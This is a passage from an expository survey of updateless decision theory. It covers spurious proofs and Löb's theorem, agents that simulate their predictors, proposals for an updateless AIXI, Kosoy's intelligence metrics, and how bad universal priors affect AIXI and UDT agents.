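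One commenter asked what this adds to the simpler method of replacing each call to agent() with a constant and running the program. Slepnev conceded that it adds little, except when world() contains a differently written program that provably returns the same value as agent(). Such programs include predictors and copies that do not run the agent's exact code.

Another comment shows that it is not enough for Dai's mathematical intuition to give accurate probabilities. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The intuition assigns 99 percent to "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and 99 percent to "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first because its antecedent is false, but the agent gets 995 less than it could have. Using proofs instead of probabilities does not fully remove this problem.

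### The choice between five and ten dollars

Let world() pay 5 dollars if the agent takes a five-dollar note and 10 if it takes a ten-dollar note. Suppose that the agent stops searching once it has one theorem for each action. It finds that taking the five gives 5, and then happens to find

agent() = ten → world() = 0.

The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. The antecedent of the second theorem is now false, so the theorem is true. Such a proof is called spurious because, although logically valid, it depends on the agent not taking the action and doesn't show what the action would lead to. This failure is known as the 5-and-10 problem.

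So far this shows only that a spurious theorem would be true if the agent found it. Whether PA proves the theorem is a further question, and Löb's theorem can be used to show that it sometimes does. Write □φ for "PA proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem states that

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if PA has a proof of it, then PA can prove φ. PA can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement would be reliable only if it already proves that statement. When φ is "0 = 1", the conditional states that PA is consistent, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

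Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to derive the wrong choice. Suppose the agent tests possible utilities one at a time for each action and records the first for which a proof exists. It tests utility 5 first for taking the five, and utility 0 first for taking the ten. Let φ be "agent() = five". The following argument works in PA.

1. The code of world() yields a proof that taking the five gives 5. The agent tests this value first, so it records 5 for the five.
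2. Assume □φ, so that PA proves agent() = five.
3. The agent returns only one action, so PA also proves agent() ≠ ten.
4. PA therefore proves agent() = ten → world() = 0, because the antecedent is provably false.
5. The agent tests 0 first for the ten, so it records 0 and never tests 10.
6. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five, which is φ.

PA has proved □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it proves φ without the assumption, and if PA is sound, the agent takes the five.

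Steps 1 and 5 require that PA can prove the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen works out the result for every order. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the ten, it takes the five exactly when the first value it tests for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first value it tests for the five. If it had tested 7 first for the ten, it would have taken the ten, even though no action pays 7.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, separates the agent from the program that supplies its proofs. The agent takes any action that comes with a valid proof that it is best. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". The program searches for a proof of X and gives the agent any it finds. If a proof exists, the agent takes the five, which makes the first half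 of X true and the second half vacuously true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □X → X and therefore, by Löb's theorem, X.

A programmer could build such a supplier by accident. Suppose world() performs a long calculation before paying out the ten. The intended proof must follow the calculation, which makes it long, but the spurious proof can ignore it. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same proof would lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason. Löb's theorem also remains relevant when the agent's resources are limited, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited memory and processing speed.

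### Keeping spurious proofs out

Slepnev's first agent avoids the problem by searching every proof up to its length limit before it acts. If the limit is high enough to include the intended proofs, they exclude the spurious ones, as in Newcomb's problem. But if an intended proof is longer than the limit, the agent may find only a spurious one. Somebody therefore has to choose the limit, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which presents joint work by Slepnev and Nesov, calls it a "magic constant" that cannot be derived from the code of the world alone.

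A more direct solution would define which conditionals are spurious. One reader suggested rejecting a conditional if its shortest proof refutes the antecedent or proves the consequent outright. The reply was that this test would give wrong answers if someone adjusted the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

The 2011 agent has no length limit. It has access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. The oracle can also report whether a statement has a proof, because a program can search for the proof and stop when it finds one. The agent follows three rules:

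1. If PA proves that agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for every action a a utility u such that PA proves agent() = a → world() = u.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Slepnev and Nesov call the first rule "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take it and make PA unsound. So if PA is sound, it proves no such thing, and the agent never uses the rule. In Newcomb's problem, if PA proved a second, different utility for one-boxing, it would also prove that the agent does not take one box, and the first rule would make the agent take one box. So the intended theorems are the only ones. The rule also blocks the derivation for the five and the ten. If PA proved that the agent takes the five, it would also prove that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent would take the ten.

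This agent always takes the action that PA proves to be best, if there is one. The drawback is that the agent is ignorant about itself, since PA cannot prove in advance which action it will take. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and doubts whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. He nevertheless shows that, for the agents he studies, no other kind of search guarantees the best action. The agent must first test, for every action, a value at least as high as any possible outcome. If PA could prove that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record that value for the action and therefore take it. This has the same effect as the first rule.

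The method also fails if PA cannot prove any utility for some action, which often happens in games between agents with different payoffs. It does not carry over easily to probabilities either. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

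No computer can contain a halting oracle. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) therefore describes an agent that runs on an ordinary computer and sets its own limit on proof length. The agent first searches until it has proved one theorem for each action, linking that action to a utility. L is the length of the longest of these proofs. The agent then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it does not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest utility from the first search.

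Suppose that the first search finds a spurious proof that taking the ten gives 0. L is probably larger than the length of the code of world(), because a proof has to state what it proves. The second search is then long enough to include the intended proof that taking the ten gives 10. Together, the two proofs show that the agent does not take the ten. This makes the agent take the ten, so PA has proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, the agent therefore cannot have found the spurious proof. This argument fails if the intended proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. It also depends on how the world program is written, so a logically equivalent program may break it.

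Another proposal has the agent act at random with a tiny probability, so that every action is possible. In Newcomb's problem, agent() runs once for the prediction and once for the action. If the two runs draw separate random numbers, a random change in the action doesn't affect the prediction, so taking both boxes looks 1,000 dollars better, whatever the agent usually does. One-boxing can look better only if the runs share their random numbers. In the discussion of the 2011 post, a participant called such sharing unrealistic for cases such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect.

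### When more reasoning power does harm

An agent that avoids spurious proofs can still do badly if it learns too much about its predictor. In a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire calculation. Once it knows the prediction, it treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot fully simulate the agent, but it can foresee this choice by general reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas a weaker agent might have got $1 million.

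*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) makes this precise with two formal systems, PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The post compares two ways of assigning the systems to the agent and the predictor, with a large limit N on proof length.

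| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to length N | PA, without limit | One box | 1,000,000 |
| PA, without limit | ZFC, up to length N | Both boxes | 1,000 |

In the first case, ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, PA can prove this by tracing the agent's limited calculation. The agent therefore learns that the box is full if and only if it takes one box. It finds no proof that it can get 1,001,000, finds a proof that one-boxing brings 1,000,000, and takes one box.

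In the second case, the predictor's calculation is the limited one, so PA can prove what the prediction is. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes brings 1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both brings 1,000 and does not prove that any choice brings more, so the agent again takes both. This argument can be carried out quickly in ZFC, so the predictor predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

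The post notes that one might defend two-boxing in the second case, because PA cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. But the post still calls it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing would bring nothing and does not prove that it would bring a million. Choosing a policy before making any observations doesn't help here, because the agent calculates the prediction instead of observing it.

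Soares and Fallenstein describe a related game by Slepnev. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the sum is at most 10, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, predicts the 9, and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. The human wins 9 dollars and the agent wins 1, even though the human cannot predict the agent in any detail.

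### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein compare proof search with a graphical version of UDT. The graphical version would add a node for the agent's algorithm to the causal decision theorist's diagram, with arrows to everything that depends on the algorithm's output. The agent would set this node instead of its physical action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, changing the node changes both actions.

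They judge this account incomplete because nobody knows how to draw the graph. A detailed description of the world would list atoms or transistors, and the agent would have to recognise which of them carry out its algorithm, even if another machine ran it in a different programming language. Finding exact copies would not be enough. An opponent might do what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier for the two programs, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but the agent can calculate this only if its graph already links the opponent to its algorithm correctly. The account also does not specify how a change in one algorithm should affect others that correlate with it but do not refer to it.

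Proof search removes the need for a graph, because proving anything about world() requires identifying the agent and its copies within it. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that PA proves will lead to one of them. In the earlier blackmail case with an old copy of the agent's code, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent finds a proof that refusing leads to this outcome and no proof that paying does, so it refuses.

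Soares and Fallenstein find this account more complete but still unsatisfactory. They accept the halting oracle, since the algorithm is meant to define the best policy, not to run on a computer. They are more concerned that it needs a proof of a definite outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the world involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

The account also gives wrong answers about other programs. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it proves that if the program returned Med, the outcome would be 3. If the algorithm tests Med before High, it recommends Med to this program. The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, because it would act on any such proof and so contradict it. Slepnev had warned in 2010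 that his method would fail if one agent used it to reason about another. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what "would happen" if the program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

A version that maximizes expected utility would have to condition on the statement that the agent follows a given policy. If the agent were certain that it would not follow the policy, the conditional probabilities would be undefined, as they are for an evidential agent. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein doubted that reasoning about logical implications was the right approach, and were not sure that any satisfactory method existed. They thought a theory of logical uncertainty might help, because an agent that does not yet know what it will do can still give each of its options a positive probability.

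## Up to 2014: the first proposals to join updateless choice with universal induction

The agents that search for proofs already know their world program. An agent that starts without this knowledge, as AIXI does, would have to weigh every program that might describe its world, and Solomonoff's universal prior is one way to weigh them. In 2011 members of LessWrong began to discuss whether an updateless agent could use that prior.

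### The call for a "UDT-AIXI"

*Does Solomonoff always win*, a LessWrong post of 23 February 2011, compares an agent that predicts with the universal prior to a human in several guessing games. In one game, both players state a probability for each coming bit and score the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual bit. The human cannot get ahead by more than a constant, even if no program could generate the sequence. In another game, each player must call 0 or 1, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. If every bit is the opposite of the agent's call, the agent loses a dollar every round. The winnings of a player who always calls 0 and a player who always calls 1 add up to zero, so at any time at least one of them has not lost money overall.

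Commenters objected that this game magnifies tiny errors. On such a sequence the agent's probabilities approach one half, and the remaining difference costs it a full dollar only because it must make a call. Paul Christiano, another forum member, suggested that an agent able to randomize its calls could do better. The example still shows that a guarantee about prediction may not carry over to decisions when the world depends on what the agent would do.

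A commenter, probably Vladimir Nesov, then listed weaknesses that AIXI has even in computable universes. AIXI considers only how its percepts depend on an explicit input of action symbols, so it overlooks copies of itself elsewhere in the world. Two identical AIXI agents would therefore defect against each other. In Newcomb's problem, AIXI's choice would depend on how much weight it gives to programs that reward one-boxing versus two-boxing. In counterfactual mugging, it would refuse to pay because it updates. The doubts that followed this comment probably came from Vladimir Slepnev.

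Nesov also held that AIXI miscounts worlds with several copies of the agent. Suppose a coin toss leads to 1,000 identical agents after heads and one after tails, and all of them observe the same things. Going left earns an agent 1 after heads, and going right earns it 100 after tails. If AIXI has a separate program for each agent's percepts, it counts the heads world 1,000 times. Left then scores 1,000 and right scores 100, although right is better if each world counts once.

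Whether AIXI makes this mistake depends on how its programs pick out an agent. If a program gives the agent's position in space, it needs about as many bits for each copy as for the lone agent, so the weights of the copies add up. If it instead gives the copy's number in a list, it needs about ten more bits to choose among 1,000 copies. Each copy then has about a thousandth of the lone agent's weight, so the copies together have about the same weight as the lone agent.

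Nesov concluded that "someone should really write up an UDT-AIXI that doesn't have these problems," and he expected this to be straightforward. People were using AIXI in arguments as a definition of impressive capability, and he wanted a stronger one.

Slepnev had tried to write a UDT-AIXI a few days earlier but stopped because he did not know enough mathematics. It would probably be uncomputable, like AIXI, and he asked how an uncomputable agent could find itself in a computable universe.

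Nesov replied that Slepnev was taking AIXI too literally. Nesov saw AIXI as advice to other agents, a mathematical definition of the action they should take, even if none of them could compute that action in full. A UDT-AIXI would likewise define what a given learning agent should do. This addresses the objection that nobody could build one, but it doesn't explain how a world program could contain a predictor that correctly foresees an uncomputable policy. Later work used oracles to handle this problem.

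### From AIXI's rule to an updateless rule

Nesov's proposal, given in words, starts from Dai's theory, has the agent choose among whole policies as in UDT1.1, and uses the universal prior over world programs. The utility is the expected reward on one of the agent's observation channels, counted over the programs that "contain" the agent.

The recipe is easier to compare with AIXI if both are written as rules for choosing a policy. Let h be the history so far, π a policy, and q a program of length ℓ(q).

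AIXI: π* = arg max(π) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π), summed over the programs q that reproduce h

UDT-AIXI: π* = arg max(π) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, π), summed over all programs q

Each agent then takes the action π*(h). R(q, π) is the total reward that q returns from now on if it receives the actions of π one at a time. U(q, π) is the utility of the whole run of q, given that everything in q that depends on the agent's decisions behaves as if the agent's policy were π. Utilities must stay within fixed bounds so that the second sum converges.

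Hutter states the first rule in his own notation. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* writes the probability of future percepts as the weight of all programs that fit both the past and those percepts, divided by the weight of all programs that fit the past. The divisor is the same for every policy, so the rule above can omit it.

The second rule combines several sources. The 2011 discussion contains no formula, and McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 does not specify the weights. His formula becomes the rule above if the weights are 2^(−ℓ(q)) and the mathematical intuition correctly predicts, with certainty, how each program would run under each policy.

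Extending the sum to all programs would not by itself change AIXI's choices, because its environments respond only to actions already taken. The rules can lead to different choices when a program can query π. The three programs A, B and C from the earlier illustration of the universal prior, with weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, provide an example. After the symbols "01", B gives a reward of 1 for going left and C gives 3 for going right. A never shows "01", but suppose that it now checks what the agent would do after "01" and gives a reward of 1 if the agent would go left.

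| Action after "01" | AIXI's sum (B and C) | Updateless sum (A, B and C) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/32 | 1/8 + 1/32 = 10/64 |
| Right | 3/64 | 3/64 |

AIXI still goes right, and the updateless agent goes left. A has the same role here as the heads world in counterfactual mugging.

The updateless choice depends on the length of a program that the agent's observations have refuted. If A were 7 bits long instead of 3, its weight would be 1/128, left would score 5/128 against 6/128 for right, and the updateless agent would go right as well. A could be that long on a different universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates the result that changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence. That guarantee doesn't extend to updateless choice, because however long the agent goes on observing, its choice after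 "01" can still depend on the weight its machine gave to A.

Slepnev asked how to formally define when a program "contains" the agent. Nesov proposed keeping every program whose history changes with the policy, and reading the agent's reward from that history. He thought this would also stop the agent from destroying its own hardware, since only worlds that the agent had some influence over would count. But one world may contain several instances of the agent that follow the same policy, observe different things and receive different rewards. Nesov did not know what the utility of such a world should be, and suggested that the notion of learning from rewards might break down there.

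*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, from December 2011, uses the fact that the universal prior assigns a probability to every finite string of bits. Someone who likes certain strings could ask a UDT agent to influence the prior to make those strings more probable. This approach avoids looking for people or objects inside the history of an unknown physics program.

Slepnev's remaining objection concerned logical counterfactuals. Once the programs and the utility function are fixed, so is everything that will happen. If the agent takes action A, an ideal reasoner that knows all mathematical truths can derive that action B would have brought a billion dollars and action C a trillion, because any conditional with a false antecedent is true. Nesov answered that such a reasoner makes sense only from the point of view of an agent that is still deciding. This answer restricts how one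 may use the rule, but it does not define U(q, π) for policies the agent does not follow.

### Existential despair

The 2011 discussion treated AIXI as a mathematical function. Later that year, Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* examined how an approximate version would behave on a physical computer. People had already noticed that such an agent might dismantle itself for spare parts, because it assumes its percepts will continue whatever happens to its hardware. Christiano argued that it would probably behave erratically long before that.

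In his example, the computer sits in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. A short program describes the laws and initial state of the universe, and another 10,000 bits are enough to define the signals on the wires. The agent can then explain its percepts in two ways:

- In Model 1, the agent's outputs determine the signals on the output wire, and physics governs everything else.
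- In Model 2, physics governs everything, including the computer in the box, and the program ignores the outputs it receives from the agent.

The models make identical predictions, because the physical computer puts the same signals on the output wire as the agent outputs. Model 1 needs extra code to find that wire and override the signals that physics would produce there. Christiano estimates the difference at around 10,000 bits, so Model 2 has about 2^10,000 times the weight of Model 1.

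An agent that accepts Model 2 believes that its choice makes no difference. Model 2 therefore adds the same amount to the value of every action, and the remaining models determine the agent's choice. Model 1 may not prevail among these, because many stranger programs are shorter. One of them follows Model 2 until the agent outputs a particular string of 19 bits, and then gives a large reward. The agent would try that string, receive nothing unusual, and go on to the next string.

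A commenter replied that for each program that adds a reward after some string, another subtracts the same reward, so the two should cancel. Christiano had already called it outlandishly unlikely that all such models would cancel. The cancellation would also have to be extremely precise, because if one program is one bit shorter than the other, it has twice the weight, and the difference can still exceed the weight of Model 1 by a factor of 2 to the power of several thousand.

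Another objection is that AIXI cannot simulate itself, so it would not consider Model 2. This is true of exact AIXI. Christiano replied that he cannot simulate himself either, yet he believes that physics explains his behaviour. He did think that limited computing power might help. The agent can check nearly every signal on the output wire against Model 1, since it knows what it sent, but it has time to check only a few against Model 2. It might therefore come to favour Model 1.

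He did not expect this to last. A sensible reasoner should allow that a model might be exactly right even where the reasoner cannot check the results. The agent might also observe its own circuits, and Model 1 would then explain little that physics did not already explain.

The despair comes from how AIXI defines the effect of an action. In Model 2 the simulated computer runs the agent's algorithm, so the signal on the wire depends logically on what that algorithm outputs. Dai's theory would count this dependence, so an updateless agent could accept Model 2 and still care which output it chose, provided it recognised its algorithm inside the physics.

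### Scoring a program by the decision to create it

The problem of how an agent should learn about a world that includes its own hardware became known as naturalized induction. Vanessa Kosoy approached it by changing a measure of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score. Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013) objected that the measure ignores the computing resources an agent uses, treats the agent as unbreakable, and defines success by what the agent senses instead of what happens in the world.

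She proposed to score the program that someone loads into a given machine. Writing the program is then a decision, made by an engineer or by natural selection, and each decision theory yields a different score. An evidential score averages utility over the universes in which the machine contains program Q, so Q scores higher for being common in good universes even if it does nothing to make them good. A causal score is calculated as if an outside intervention had inserted Q, so it favours programs that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

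Her first updateless score compared two estimates of utility with the same limit on running time, only one of which was given the information that the program was Q. This information makes no difference when there is too little time to use it, or when unlimited time allows the other estimate to derive it. Kosoy therefore used the running time at which the difference between the estimates was largest, but the results for different programs were not comparable, and she later called the attempt unsatisfactory.

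*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (21 February 2014) contains the first version of the metric she went on to develop. It uses a model of logical uncertainty that Benja Fallenstein had proposed. The model gives every statement in a formal system a probability of one half, then conditions on there being no contradiction with a proof of length D or less. The value of a decision c is the expected utility given "the algorithm produces c", at the largest D for which that statement still has positive probability. In simple problems, the consequences of each decision have short proofs, while any proof of which decision the algorithm makes is long. The calculation therefore stops after finding a decision's consequences but before ruling the decision out.

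The agent also needs some initial idea of how its hardware works. Kosoy called this the innate model N. It might describe a universal Turing machine with sensory registers whose contents can change in any way. A hypothesis H about the universe has the weight

2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

where L(H) is its length, t(H) the time for which it agrees with N, and t a constant that expresses how long N can be expected to hold. If t is 100 steps, a hypothesis that violates N after 10 steps keeps about 10 percent of its universal weight. One that violates N after 100 steps keeps 63 percent, and one that never does keeps all of it.

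The score of a program q₀ is then

I(q₀) = E_H[ E_max( U(Y) | Q(Y) = q₀ ) ]

Y is the universe that H generates, U(Y) is its utility, and Q(Y) is the program found in the machine. The outer average uses the weights above, and the inner average is the logical expectation at the largest usable D. The formula conditions on q₀ within each hypothesis, so a program does not score higher for being typical of universes with high utility.

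Kosoy described this version as "partially updated", and two weeks later she listed its problems. Nobody knew how to choose t, and favouring universes that agree with N amounts to an update that UDT would not make. The metric also handled counterfactual mugging badly if the agent did not exist in the other world, because Q(Y) then has no program to read. Finally, an agent that discovered even a small, very early violation of N would lose all grounds for trusting its own reasoning or holding any belief. This would happen, for example, if N described the agent as a human brain down to its elementary particles and the agent learned that it was a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules.

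### Two universes

The second version, of March 2014, separates the universe in which someone chooses the program from the universe in which the results count:

I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L( U(Y) | Q(X) = q ) ] | N ]

Hypothesis T generates an ideal universe X, where the hardware always obeys its own laws. Hypothesis D generates the physical universe Y, where the hardware may break or may not exist. T is weighted by the universal prior conditional on N, and D by the unconditional universal prior. Utility depends only on Y, and the program q is read only from X.

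The logical expectation, E_L, connects the two universes by estimating what Q(X) = q implies about Y. Nothing passes physically between them. If Y contains a computer built by the kind of process that X describes, the choice of q in X is evidence about the program in that computer. The choice is also evidence about a prediction if Y contains only a predictor that works out what the agent would do. The second version can therefore handle counterfactual mugging even if the agent exists in only one of the two worlds. Physical universes with no logical connection to q add the same amount to every program's score.

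To calculate E_L, Kosoy wrote the utility as a binary fraction and compared proofs about each digit. The expected value of a digit is the probability that a random string of bits encodes a proof of "Q(X) = q implies that the digit is 1", given that it encodes a proof of either that statement or "Q(X) = q implies that the digit is 0". Each extra bit halves a proof's weight, so a 30-bit proof that follows from the intended consequences would have 2^50 times the weight of an 80-bit proof of the opposite that depends on refuting Q(X) = q. Spurious proofs therefore do little harm if they are much longer than the intended ones, but a shorter one would still distort the result, as it could for Slepnev's agents.

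This comes close to the schematic rule for UDT-AIXI, except that it conditions X on the laws of the hardware. It weighs all physical universes by the universal prior and never updates those weights. However, it ranks programs for a particular machine, taking their side effects and running time into account, rather than defining an ideal policy.

Kosoy now needed a utility function for every possible universe, including those that do not contain the things the agent cares about. She illustrated a solution with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Her method decodes any universe as the history of such a grid and separates the cells that obey the rules from those that break them. It applies the agent's original utility function to the first group and a simple rule, such as assigning zero to each cell, to the second. Kosoy observed that such an agent does not have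 to expect its universe to obey the rules, but may strongly prefer that it does. Whether weights on worlds express beliefs or preferences became a separate debate.

### A childhood before the decision

The second version still depended too heavily on the choice of universal machine. Kosoy imagined a universe inhabited by "Snarks", which produce huge utility when they see a robot whose program is "000000…". They eat any other robot, with equally bad results. Some universal machines give this universe nearly all the prior weight. The metric would then rate "000000…" as the most intelligent program, although it does nothing intelligent.

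More observations cannot correct this, because the metric scores the program before it has observed anything. Changing the prior over Y would not be enough, because the prior over X determines which robots in Y the choice of program affects. The problem resembles the updateless agent's dependence on the length of A, but here the program's code can also bring rewards merely by being present in the world.

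Kosoy's answer was to add a learning phase, which she called a Cartesian childhood. A "child" machine receives the same inputs as an "adult" machine but has no outputs of its own. It writes a program into a special memory, and at a time set by the human operator this program is loaded into the adult. The metric scores the child's program q by replacing the condition Q(X) = q with

Q(X, t(X)) = Q*(X; q)

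The left side is the content of the special memory at the end of childhood, t(X). The right side is what q would have written there if it had received the inputs that occur in X. The condition fixes what the child produces but not which code produces it. Snarks therefore can no longer reward the child's code for its appearance, though they can still react to the adult's. A good child program would gather evidence about whether it lived among Snarks before choosing a program for the adult.

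This gives up part of the original aim. The child reasons like AIXI, as if nothing in the world could damage it or react to its computations, and only the adult treats itself as a physical object. Kosoy hoped for a theorem showing that the new metric depends only weakly on the universal machine, but she had not yet formulated one. She also expected a similar bias in the weights on proofs, and proposed an earlier "fetus" stage in which the system would learn mathematics without external input.

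A reader asked Kosoy to work out the metric for a concrete device, such as a thermostat or a 32-bit adder. She replied that a literal calculation would be very complicated, because the Solomonoff probabilities are uncomputable and she was not sure anyone had yet found the right definition of the logical probabilities. She suggested that a demonstration might use a computable set of universes instead.

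## From 2015: what the weights on possible worlds mean

Kosoy found that her intelligence metric depended too heavily on the choice of universal machine. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that AIXI has the same weakness. A pure predictor can make up for a poor choice of machine with enough data, but an agent's actions affect which data it sees. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes machines for which AIXI never collects the data it would need to make up for the poor choice.

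### Two bad priors for AIXI

AIXI considers all policies equally good under a prior that Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior. If AIXI has a lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions, 0 and 1, this prior can be built from an ordinary universal machine U. Each program for the new machine consists of m extra bits followed by a program p for U. The new machine runs p but flips AIXI's action in every cycle whose extra bit is 1. If m is 1, each p appears twice with equal weight, once with the action unchanged and once with it flipped. Whichever action AIXI chooses, half of p's weight therefore goes to a run that receives 0 and half to a run that receives 1. Both actions have the same expected reward, and the same argument works for any m. AIXI's behavior then depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction is artificial, since the new machine has no programs of m bits or fewer,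 and it no longer works if AIXI's lifetime is extended while the machine stays the same.

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. They then form the new prior

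ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

which is still universal because every environment keeps some weight. As long as the agent obeys π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation changes their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, ν keeps about 99 percent of the weight. Deviating then has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, on a scale where the maximum reward in every cycle is worth 1. AIXI therefore obeys π at every point where ξ gives π an expected value above 0.01.

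For example, π might predict one bit in three correctly in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. Its average reward of one third is well above 0.01, so AIXI keeps following π even though random guessing would average one half. In a different task, π could be to do nothing.

These results undermine two arguments for treating AIXI as an ideal. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. An AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Hutter had also shown that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is unbeatable in this sense. For any policy and a rival, some environment leads both to a point where they act differently, then rewards the first policy's action forever and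 punishes the rival's.

A natural choice of machine would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. One could require that the new machine and some reference machine be able to run each other's programs with little extra code, but the choice of reference machine would be arbitrary. The requirement is also weaker than it looks, because the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

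An agent can instead explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine is used, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Kosoy favoured a learning phase in which the operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it explore. Dai replied that this cannot correct every bad prior. The agent might give a large weight to an environment exactly like our universe except that good things happen if the sun is blown up, and no training phase would test that. He added that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced. He therefore did not think that being universal was enough to make a prior right, and he wanted to know what would be.

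### Weights that no observation changes

An updating agent can escape the dogmatic prior if it accidentally deviates from π. If it then receives a reward, it has refuted ν, whose weight falls to zero. An updateless agent that follows the UDT-AIXI rule keeps ν in its sum over all programs. Keeping ν makes no difference if ν reacts only to actions taken in it, but it does make a difference if ν contains a predictor.

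Dai thought that someone could construct bad priors for UDT as well. Such a prior can be even stricter than AIXI's dogmatic prior. Suppose an environment D takes the agent's whole policy as input and gives a total reward of 1, the maximum, if the policy follows π after every possible history, including histories that never occur in D, and 0 otherwise. If D has 99 percent of the weight, following π is worth at least 0.99 and any other policy at most 0.01. A UDT agent therefore follows π even after its observations have ruled out D, and even if π gets no reward in the agent's actual world. AIXI with a dogmatic prior could abandon π once it expected almost no reward from following it.

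The choice of machine can also matter without such an extreme prior. Suppose a predictor asks the agent for 1 unit of utility in a world whose program is 10 bits long. In another world, with a program of 13 bits, the predictor gives the agent 10 units if it would have paid in the first. The weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so the policy of paying is worth

8 × (−1) + 1 × 10 = 2

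in units of the smaller weight, and the agent pays. On a machine that needs one more bit for the second world, the ratio is 16 to 1. Paying is then worth

16 × (−1) + 1 × 10 = −6,

and the agent refuses. In both cases the agent knows that it is in the first world. It pays if the second program is less than about 3.3 bits longer than the first, and nothing it observes later can affect this comparison.

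David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, notes that the choice of machine matters even for ordinary beliefs. On some machine, a very short program describes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Beliefs based on different machines would agree given unlimited evidence, but someone deciding whether to open the door has only limited evidence. For the updateless agent in the example, even unlimited evidence would not remove the dependence on the machine. A later proposal replaces the single prior with a set of priors and judges each policy by its worst case across that set.

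### Belief, reality and caring

Whether the second machine leads the agent into a mistake depends on what the weights mean. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers several interpretations.

Most people take the weights to be degrees of belief, either about which possible world is real or, if all of them are real, about which one the agent inhabits. On this view a prior can be mistaken, and a dogmatic prior is badly mistaken if disobeying π has no terrible consequences. Dai's difficulty was that a prior should represent complete ignorance, yet any prior contains some information. The universal prior, for example, contains information from the choice of machine. Giving every world the same weight is impossible because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to one.

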